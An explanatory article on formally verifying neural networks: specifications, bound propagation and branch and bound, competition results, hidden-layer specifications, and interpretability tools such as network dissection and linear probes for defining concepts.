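# Why verifying a neural network can depend on interpreting its internals, and why interpretable surrogate models may not be faithful to it

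## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the property covers, instead of testing a sample of cases. Engineers have long applied it to chips and software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but it requires an exact statement of the property in terms of numbers that the network takes in, puts out or computes on the way. Many properties people care about are not in that form. For example, the makers of a self-driving car want its vision system to notice pedestrians, but the system's input is a grid of pixel values, and no single value shows whether a pedestrian is present.

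There are two common ways around this problem. One is to interpret the numbers inside the network and state the property in terms of that interpretation, but then the proof is only as reliable as the interpretation. The other is to replace the network with a simpler model that people can read, but then any conclusion about the network depends on whether the two models agree.

### Layers, neurons and hidden activations

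A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Between input and output lie layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Work on verification mostly concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is on, or active) and turns a negative one into zero (the neuron is off). For layer i the whole computation is

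hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with h₀ = x,

where x is the input, Wᵢ the table of weights and bᵢ the list of constants. Training sets the weights and constants, and after that they stay put.

The numbers hᵢ in the layers between input and output are the hidden activations. Nobody decides in advance what they should represent. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct on the examples, and the hidden activations take whatever values produce those outputs.

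### The verification query

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the standard problem as a pair of conditions, P on the input and Q on the output, and a single claim about the network f:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

The input condition P and the output condition Q together form the specification. A verifier is a program that determines whether a network meets the specification. It searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

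The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype uses 45 small networks. Each reads five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One property in the benchmark is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here P is a set of ranges on the five measurements, and Q is a comparison of output scores. Nothing needs interpreting, because engineers defined what each input number means.

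Images do not offer that convenience, so most specifications for image classifiers are of a different kind, local stability (also called local robustness). Suppose the network predicts class c for an input x, and choose a small radius ε. The network is locally stable at x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j.

In words, no change of at most ε to each pixel can alter the prediction. This property matters because accurate classifiers often lack it, so pixel changes too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted class. When a network predicts a quantity instead of a class, its output must stay within a set tolerance. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies networks at Airbus that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads.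 When each load shifts by up to 5 percent, each predicted stress must stay within 5 percent of its original value, or within one unit if that value is small.

In both versions, the region around x is defined by a numerical range for each input value. Stability under changes that people describe in words, such as a change of weather, is harder to define mathematically.

### An example small enough to do by hand

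Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁.

We can treat h₂ and h₁ as the scores of two classes, so y is the margin by which the h₂ class wins. At the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so y = 2. Local stability at (1, 1) means that y stays positive throughout the box around that point.

The simplest way to check is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. With ε = 0.1 both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does h₂. The smallest y that these ranges allow is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. That is positive, and the proof is finished. (The true minimum is 1.8.)

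If the box is widened to ε = 0.6, the inputs range from 0.4 to 1.6, h₁ from 0 to 1.2, and h₂ from 0.8 to 3.2. Interval arithmetic then gives only y ≥ 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.8 and the property still holds. The bound is loose because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. h₂ is 0.8 only at the input (0.4, 0.4), and h₁ is 1.2 only at (1.6, 0.4), so no single input produces both values.

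Interval arithmetic is nevertheless sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true, because its ranges contain every value that can occur. But it is not complete: a complete method, given enough time, ends with either a proof or a counterexample, whereas an incomplete one may end with neither. The interval result for ε = 0.6 is inconclusive, so the −0.4 is not evidence of a fault. A real fault can be shown with an input that anyone can check. For ε = 1.2, the box contains (1, −0.2), where h₁ = 1.2, h₂ = 0.8 and y = −0.4, so the property is false.

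### How verifiers reach an answer

Splitting the problem on the state of a neuron closes the gap at ε = 0.6. The second neuron is on throughout the box, since its sum is at least 0.8, but the first may be on or off. If it is off, h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8. If it is on, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The two cases cover every input, and the bound is now exact. This works because a ReLU network is a linear function once the on-or-off state of every neuron is fixed, and computers can solve linear problems easily.

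With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases to check, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off most of the splitting into cases by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. The algorithm gives every neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds derived along the way often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Marabou, a verifier still in wide use, began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

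Such techniques are unlikely to remove the worst case, because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method. Katz and colleagues' argument for this had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. The proof builds a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is, so the sum of these terms counts the satisfied clauses. A further term for each variable, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes other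 inputs. Deciding whether the network can output the full count of clauses while all these further terms are zero therefore solves the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. So the difficulty comes from working out which neurons are on or off, not from the continuum of possible inputs.

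The leading verifiers today start from the other end, with better bounds. Interval arithmetic replaces each neuron's output with a range of constants; linear bound propagation replaces it with a range between two straight lines, and so keeps some of the dependence on the input. In the example with ε = 0.6, the difference z = x₁ − x₂ runs from −1.2 to 1.2, and over that stretch ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.6. Substituting the line for h₁ gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6, which is at least 0.2 everywhere in the box. That is enough for a proof, with no splitting. At ε = 0.8 even this fails:

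| Radius ε | Interval bound on y | Linear bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Most current tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search tree. At each node, the verifier has fixed some neurons as on or off. It computes bounds under those assumptions, drops the branch if the bounds rule out a counterexample, and otherwise picks another neuron and splits again. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors, adjusting the bounding lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

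In practice, the faster methods settle most cases. Ducoffe and colleagues ran three methods in sequence on 1,000 test points for one of their Airbus networks. A search for counterexamples refuted stability at 442 points, linear bounds proved it at 554, and a complete solver proved it at the remaining 4. Running all three took about a sixteenth as long as running only the complete solver.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

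The best measure of verification tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs all entrants on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool write over two months, solved 3,108.

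Verifiers have become much faster on the old aviation benchmark, ACAS Xu. In 2017 Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days, to prove the first property on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

A network's parameter count (its number of weights and constants) is a poor guide to whether it can be verified. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers, image networks with the architecture that language models also use, it proved stability in 123 of 200 problems. These networks have only about 70,000 parameters each, and the benchmark's designers had already made them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify.

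Stability is also hard to prove for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy (the share of images with both a correct label and a proof of stability) is 66.0 percent for a radius of 2/255, or two steps of pixel brightness. A network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255 labels 57.2 percent of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent at that radius. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN gave no answer within 1,000 seconds on about one problem in twenty.

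### Three ways a verified network can still go wrong

A verifier's "proved" leaves three things to check, and they can fail independently.

The proof itself may be wrong, since verifiers are programs and have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth (the count includes claimed counterexamples that nobody could confirm). The organisers can catch a false "proved" only when another tool finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers had filtered out the problems where they could find a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues note that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Rounding can also make a proof wrong, because the theory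 assumes real numbers while most tools compute with finite precision. Katz and colleagues conceded that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

The specification may also be wrong. The second ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and the property did not account for this. Specifications are harder to write for images, because there is no mathematical definition of the pictures a camera will actually capture. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people instead use small regions around known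 examples. They add that the first version of VNN-LIB, the field's common specification language, could not by itself express properties of hidden neurons.

Lastly, the network that is verified may differ from the one in use. Verifiers normally read a translation of the network into a common file format, ONNX, whose documentation does not define every operation precisely. Some of the competition's benchmarks depart much further from the original. One deals with database indexes that in practice consist of several networks in a tree, with each network choosing the next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switching, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers,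 and the proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes this list as input.

### Surrogate models

Sometimes people verify a surrogate model instead of the original network. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model, such as a short decision tree, built to imitate the original. A property proved for the surrogate holds for the original only if the two agree closely enough wherever the property applies. This agreement is called fidelity.

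In engineering, "surrogate" refers to the neural network itself, which quickly imitates a slow physical simulation. The Airbus networks, for example, replace calculations of structural stress that would take too long to run for every aircraft in a fleet. Proving that such a network is locally stable does not establish that the stresses it predicts match those of the simulation.

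## When does a stability property depend on what the network's internals mean?

Local stability, as usually defined, requires no interpretation of the network's internals, because the definition uses only pixel values, the radius ε and the output scores. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore class it as a geometric property, which does not depend on what the data mean, and distinguish it from domain-specific properties such as the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead.

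The network in the worked example had h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₂ − h₁. If we multiply both weights of the first neuron by 10 and change the output to y = h₂ − 0.1h₁, h₁ becomes ten times as large, but the network still computes the same function. Its stability is also unchanged. At the input (1, 1), y stays positive for every ε below 1 in both versions. In general, two networks that compute the same function are stable at the same inputs and the same radii, even if their hidden activations differ. A verifier does bound the hidden activations to reach its answer, but it treats them as plain numbers, and the bounds are correct whether or not anyone knows what the neurons respond to.

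Anyone who claims that a stability property depends on what a network's internals mean has to show where that meaning matters. It might matter when people decide which changes should not affect the output, when the property involves a concept that is neither an input nor an output, or when the changes are made to a hidden layer.

### Which changes should leave the output alone?

People want a classifier to give the same answer for two images that show the same thing. Using an ε-ball to specify this relies on a judgement that all the images in the ball show the same thing, which is safe to assume if ε is one brightness step in 255. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) makes this judgement explicit by assuming a region around the image whose points a human cannot tell apart and which therefore all have the same true class. The user supplies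 the region, and the verifier cannot check whether it meets this assumption.

A flawless search can still give a misleading result if it covers the wrong region. In the worked example, the box of radius 1.2 around (1, 1) contains the point (1, −0.2), where y is negative. That behaviour is correct unless the point should belong to the same class as (1, 1). Small regions avoid this problem but leave out many inputs. Geng and colleagues found that the balls that tools can verify are too small to contain the images of a test set.

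The same judgement arises when the inputs are sensor readings. In one benchmark in the verification competition, from Collins Aerospace, networks estimate how much useful life an aircraft component has left. The specification requires the estimate to stay stable under some changes to the readings, of between 5 and 40 percent, and to move in only one direction under others. An engineer can use knowledge of mechanical wear to decide which requirement suits which change, without examining the network's internals.

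So the choice of region depends on what the inputs and class labels mean, which is no reason to interpret a hidden layer.

### Concepts that are neither inputs nor outputs

Suppose that someone wants to prove a rule about a traffic-sign classifier: if a sign is red and octagonal, the network classifies it as a stop sign. As a verification query, the rule would be

for every image x, if red(x) ≥ s and octagonal(x) ≥ t, then f_stop(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j,

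where s and t are thresholds. The conclusion is ready for a verifier, because "stop sign" is one of the network's classes. The condition is not, because somebody must first supply the functions red and octagonal. Counting red pixels won't do, since a red lorry behind a yellow sign would pass the test. And nobody has a formula over pixels for "octagonal" that copes with signs that are tilted, half in shade or partly behind a branch.

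Gesina Schwalbe, who works on the safety of perception networks, traces this difficulty to the structure of image networks. A logical rule must be written in terms that have a meaning, and an image network has few of these. Its input pixels are not symbols for anything, and its outputs correspond only to the few concepts that the designers chose as classes. The layers between may well represent wheels, arms or octagons, but they come without an interpretation. In 2020 Schwalbe and Schels found that the mature verification tools specialised in stability properties, as one would expect if stability is the main thing people can state about images without further terms.

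The benchmarks of 2026 still largely fit this account. Where the inputs have names, people verify many kinds of property. Ladner and colleagues list rules that predicted power flows must respect an electricity grid's limits and that a controller must keep a machine within its safe states. For most of the image classifiers, including those in the traffic-sign benchmark, the specification only bounds the change to each pixel. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 specifications, none of which involves colour or shape. They cover three networks trained on German road signs, with three images per network and five sizes of pixel change per image.

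The missing terms can be read off the hidden activations, for instance with a probe (a small model trained to predict a concept from them), or defined on the image itself with a separate model. The query looks the same either way, but it covers different cases. Suppose that dirt on a sign keeps the octagon from registering in the hidden layer. If the definition of "octagonal" reads that layer, the condition of the rule is false for this image, so the rule holds automatically and the check doesn't reveal the error. A good definition on the image would reveal it. The definition that reads the hidden layer isolates a later step, which is whether the network goes on to the right class once red and octagonal have registered.

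### Can a specification refer to a hidden neuron?

Until recently, the standard notation was also an obstacle. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had variables only for inputs (names beginning with X) and outputs (names beginning with Y), so a query could not refer to a hidden neuron.

This was more a nuisance than a mathematical barrier, since one can always alter the network to pass a hidden value on to the output. Benchmark designers used the same method for other gaps in the language. For example, the language could not express a property that compared the network's output with a linear function of its input, so the designers added a connection that carried the input values through to the output. But after such changes, the file the verifier reads is no longer the file that runs in the product. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *VNN-LIB 2.0* to the similar practice of merging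 several networks into one.

Queries in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can refer to hidden neurons. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) lists hidden layers among the new features. A "declare-hidden" line in a query gives a variable name to a block of hidden activations and states its numeric type, its shape and its name in the network file. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a network reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels and has a hidden block Z of 128 numbers, and the query requires the first number in Z to be at least 0.5. The language defines Z as whatever the network computes from the input, so a counterexample has to be an input rather than a hidden pattern that no input could produce.

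Queries with hidden declarations are less portable. The designers made queries independent of the network file's names for inputs and outputs, so that a query still works after someone exports the network again. But a hidden declaration has to match a name in the file, and retraining the network may leave that name unchanged while changing what the numbers behind it represent.

With the new feature, a property can state that the first number in Z is at least 0.5, but the language has no way to record that this number means "octagonal", let alone check it. The competition's main track has not needed the feature so far. All 24 of its benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions of the language, and version 1.0 cannot express a property that refers to a hidden neuron.

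### Stability at a hidden layer

When the changes are made in a hidden layer, it is much harder to avoid asking what the activations mean. Suppose the class must stay the same when each hidden activation changes by at most r. In the original version of the worked example, the input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. In the worst case, h₁ rises by r and h₂ falls by r, which leaves y = 2 − 2r, so the network is stable for r below 1. In the rescaled version, the worst case is y = 2 − 1.1r, so the network is stable for r up to about 1.8. At r = 1.5, only the rescaled version meets the requirement, even though both versions give the same output for every input.

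Distances between images have a scale that doesn't depend on the network, because a given change in brightness is the same whichever network processes the image. Distances between hidden activations have no such independent scale, so someone has to justify counting a change of 1.5 in a particular neuron as small.

Huang and colleagues' method has this problem because it defines safety at every layer. For layer k, they take a region of activations around those that the image produces, and they call the network safe at that layer if every activation in the region leads to the same class. They assume that the region contains only activations that a human observer believes are close enough to the original to receive the same class. This assumption makes sense at the input layer, where people can look at the pictures, but it is strange deeper in the network. The first hidden layer of their handwritten-digit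 classifier has 21,632 activations, and people have no beliefs about which lists of 21,632 numbers should receive the same class. Huang and colleagues support the assumption by citing the observation that deeper layers respond less and less to irrelevant changes, until a simple linear boundary can separate the classes. But that is a general tendency of deep networks, and it doesn't show that the assumption holds for a particular region.

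The method searches a region by applying manipulations. At the input, a manipulation models a change such as a scratch or a different camera angle. In a hidden layer, it adds a fixed amount to some of the activations or subtracts it from them. The search starts from the activations of the image, applies one manipulation after another until it leaves the region, and checks the class at each step. It can visit only finitely many points, so it is exhaustive only if the steps are fine enough that it cannot miss a change of class between two of them. Finding such steps is impractical, so the method refines the search from layer to layer. The region at layer k, mapped back one layer, must cover the region at layer k − 1, and the steps at layer k must be able to reproduce every step at layer k − 1. Under these conditions, if the search at layer k finds no change of class, the coarser search at layer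 k − 1 would find none either.

In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network with two inputs to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. They took a region extending one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), and the tool checked a three-by-three grid of points in it. All nine had the same class, although parts of the region belonged to the other class. The tool then moved to the first hidden layer and varied 2 of its 20 neurons. These variations, mapped back to the input, gave a different set of points, including one in the other class that the first check had missed.

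The search didn't require knowing what the two neurons responded to, because the hidden region was only a means of searching the input region, and the input region was what justified it. Interval arithmetic uses hidden regions in the same way when it bounds h₁ and h₂ before it bounds y. A hidden region used like this needs no interpretation, but a failure inside it needs checking, because the hidden values may not come from any input in the input region. For example, the inconclusive −0.4 that interval arithmetic gave at ε = 0.6 comes from a pair of hidden values that only the input (1, −0.2) produces, and that input lies well outside the box. Huang and colleagues' tool checks such cases by searching for an input that matches the hidden activations, and it discards activations that have no matching input.

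In their image experiments, by contrast, the analysis began at a hidden layer, and the hidden region was itself the specification. For handwritten digits, the tool selected up to 150 activations in the first hidden layer and let each of them change by up to 1. It selected those furthest from the layer's average, on the reasoning that extreme activations carry more explicit knowledge. For most images, changing fewer than about 100 activations was enough to alter the class. In VGG16, a large photograph classifier, changing 6,346 of the 3.2 million activations in the second layer changed the class of one street sign image to "bird house", while another street sign image kept its class with changes to 20,000 activations.

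The tool maps the altered activations behind the "bird house" result back to a picture, so a person can judge whether it still shows a street sign. For a set of small colour photographs, Huang and colleagues report that people could recognise the changes. The verdict on the other sign comes with no such picture. It covers a region that a numerical rule picked out, and there is no evidence that a person would class everything in that region alike. It isn't a full proof for the region either, because the exact conditions for refining the steps took too much computation and the tool used approximate ones.

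The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, which concerns texts such as questions to a chatbot about whether it is human, has a better way of giving a hidden region its meaning. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels the list. If we count the two as one system, the list is a hidden layer. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers made variants that keep the meaning by altering characters and words and by having another language model rephrase the whole sentence. They then took the smallest box that contains the lists for all the variants, and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in it. The size of the box comes from actual paraphrases, so "small" has a definition here. But the box also contains every point between those lists, and a sentence that lands on one of those points could mean something else.

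### Meaning from outside the network

People can define a concept like "octagonal" without reference to the network they want to verify, so the need for such terms does not by itself show that anyone must interpret the network.

Some changes can be defined by a formula alone. Brightening an image adds the same amount b to every pixel. In the worked example, this moves the input from (1, 1) to (1 + b, 1 + b), where y = 2 + 2b, so no amount of brightening alters the class, but stability in the ε-ball fails at ε = 1. A verifier designed for brightness has to check only a line of inputs, whereas the ball includes every combination of pixel changes. VeeP, a tool from 2022, applies this idea to properties such as brightness and hue. It splits a range of changes into smaller steps and runs an existing verifier on each one. On average, it verified 96 percent of the maximally certifiable neighbourhoods,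 the widest ranges of change that a proof could cover, in 29 minutes.

Checking whether a network is stable under camera movement requires a model of the scene. For a competition benchmark on indoor robots, the designers simulated a camera moving a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, through a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel and gave these ranges to the verifiers. The ranges also include images that no camera position would produce, so a proof covers more than the movement, and a counterexample may not correspond to any movement.

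Other benchmarks put a generative model, a network that produces images, in front of the network under test. In one, the network under test is a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The generator produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. When the two networks are joined, the inputs are named quantities again, so an engineer can require the control command to stay within a certain range for every position and heading in a region.

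The most ambitious approach starts from an ordinary sentence. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use the example of a bird classifier that should give the right answer "even if its beak is occluded". No fixed set of pixels corresponds to the beak, because it is in a different place in every photograph. Their system therefore builds a new specification for each image, in these steps:

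1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts an object ("bird beak") and an operation. The operation must be one of nine, such as removing the object, adding noise to it or making it brighter.
2. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description in words, draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves the box or rejects it. After a rejection, the system answers "unknown".
4. A program writes a standard stability query, in which the pixels inside the box may change as the operation allows and the predicted class must stay the same.
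5. An ordinary verifier, with no modifications, answers the query.

Elboher and colleagues tested the approach on a set of photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of credit applicants, and checked the results by hand. In the first step, the language models extracted the right object or operation in 85 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The best single setting of the detector was right 55 percent of the time, and the worst 23 percent. At least one setting was right in 83 percent of cases, but a user has to know which one to benefit from that, so the approval step matters a good deal. For the credit data the corresponding figure was 100 percent, because "age" is a column in the table. The gap between the two datasets gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to locate a feature in unnamed pixels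 than in named columns.

Elboher and colleagues write that the framework does not sacrifice soundness, which is true of the query that reaches the verifier. But if the box lies on the wing instead of the beak, the proof is sound but applies to the wing. Even a well-placed box includes some background because it is a rectangle. The system also handles one photograph at a time, so it cannot express a rule such as "every red octagon is a stop sign". Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound recordings, with an example about a siren and drilling noise, but they did not build the part that would locate the sounds.

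Rules about all images are possible if another neural network supplies the definition. In 2022 Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed to make separately trained networks part of the specification. To prove that a car stops at stop signs, one trains a reference network g to recognise stop signs and then asks a verifier to show that

for every image x, if g(x) = stop sign, then f(x) = brake,

where f is the driving network. A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network with a shared input. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the two by hand, whereas version 2.0 lets them declare both.

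Because the property must hold for every image, the verifier looks for any grid of pixels that g labels a stop sign and on which f does not brake, whether or not it shows a real stop sign. Since g is also a neural network, small pixel changes can flip its answers, and a thorough search is likely to turn up odd images that g wrongly labels as stop signs. Such a counterexample reveals a fault in g, not in f. If the verifier finds a proof, f brakes on everything that g labels a stop sign, but the proof does not cover real stop signs that g misses.

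In each of these approaches, the user no longer has to trust an interpretation of the original network but has to trust something else instead:

| Source of the definition | A property it can express | A property it cannot express | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (VeeP) | The class stays the same under any hue shift up to a limit | The class stays the same when only the beak changes | The formula matches the change as it occurs in real images |
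| Image generator (taxiing benchmark) | The control command stays in range for every position and heading in a region | Anything about scenes the generator does not produce | The generated images resemble what the camera records |
| Object detector (Elboher and colleagues) | The species stays the same when the beak in this photograph is hidden | A rule about all photographs | The box lies on the beak |
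| Reference network (Xie, Kersting and Neider) | The car brakes whenever there is a stop sign | A rule about a concept for which nobody has trained a network | The reference network is correct, even on the strange images a search turns up |

The properties in the table all concern the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same properties. Other requirements concern the network's internals. For example, an engineer might want the braking score to depend on the neurons that represent pedestrians, and two networks with identical behaviour can differ in that respect. This requirement is not well defined until someone has interpreted the hidden layer and identified which neurons represent pedestrians.

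For requirements on behaviour alone, interpreting the hidden layer is never strictly necessary, and the choice between an internal and an external definition is a practical one. One consideration is how much computation verification takes. If a reference network defines "octagonal" externally, the verifier has to process it together with the original network, which adds neurons to split on. An internal definition that is a linear function of activations the original network already computes adds no neurons, so it requires less computation, provided that it does pick out octagons.

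## How are meanings assigned to hidden activations?

An internal definition of "octagonal" is a concept map, a function g that takes the hidden activations h of a layer and returns a number for how strongly the concept is present. A specification can then require g(h) ≥ t for some threshold t. Some methods search the network for a concept that a person has chosen, while others search for patterns in the activations and name them afterwards.

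### Labelling single neurons

The simplest concept map is a single neuron. Someone looks at the images that excite it most, sees that they all show bicycle wheels, and labels it "wheel". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image networks, which apply the same neuron at every position in the image. Such a repeated neuron is known as a filter, and it produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds. The method also needs a collection of photographs in which people have marked concepts, 1,197 of them in this case, from colours to whole scenes. It has four steps:

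1. Run all the photographs through the network and find, for each filter, the level that its activation exceeds only 0.5 percent of the time.
2. Enlarge the filter's map to the size of the photograph and mark the area above that level.
3. Compare this area with the area that people marked for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both divided by the area in either, added up over the photographs.
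4. Give the filter the label of the best-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The result is a statement such as "this filter detects lamps". The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, since two equally large areas reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that excited each filter most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. These figures exclude filters whose meaning people had not agreed on.

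The images that activate a filter most strongly can also make it seem better at detecting a concept than it is. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that the best single filter for "dog" marked no part of the dog in many photographs of dogs.

### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons have no single meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and their activations make poor conditions in a specification. If a specification uses "this neuron is at least 0.5" to mean "the text mentions a city", the condition also holds for dates and code, so a counterexample may have nothing to do with cities.

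One explanation is that a layer has too few neurons to give each concept its own. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this hypothesis in very small networks.

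Suppose a layer of two neurons records three features of a photograph, with wheels as (1, 0), lettering as (0, 1) and a face as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is on for both wheels and faces, so neither label fits it. The combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is a better face detector. It equals 1 for a face, 0.6 for wheels and 0.8 for lettering, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out the face. But if wheels and lettering appear together, the activations add up to (1, 1) and the detector gives 1.4 with no face in the picture. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few appear in any one input. A verifier's search has to cover wheels and lettering appearing together, even though a test on ordinary photographs might never include that pair.

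Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also form in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Single neurons still match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of neurons do. Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's last filter layer so that each new unit was a random mixture of the 256 old ones, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. The rotated layer still contains the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. A method that searches for the right mixture can therefore recover concepts that no single unit matches.

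### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is such a method. To build one for "octagonal":

1. Collect images that contain an octagon and images that do not.
2. Run them through the trained network, whose weights stay frozen, and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The classifier consists of a weight for each neuron and a constant:

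g(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b, with the concept present if g(h) > 0.

The activations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The list of weights w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side where the concept is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named w the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

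Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two images with octagons give the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two images without octagons give (1, 2) and (0, 1). The weights w = (1, −1) with b = 0 separate the two groups, because g is 1 for both images with octagons and −1 for both without. A new image with activations (1.2, 1.0) has g = 0.2, so it is narrowly classified as containing an octagon. Probes usually turn g into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which gives 0.55 for the new image and 0.73 for the two octagon images. If a specification required a probability of at least 0.9, none of these images would qualify. A verifier can check this requirement without computing the sigmoid, because σ(g) always rises with g, so a probability of at least 0.9 is the same condition as g ≥ ln 9, or about 2.2.

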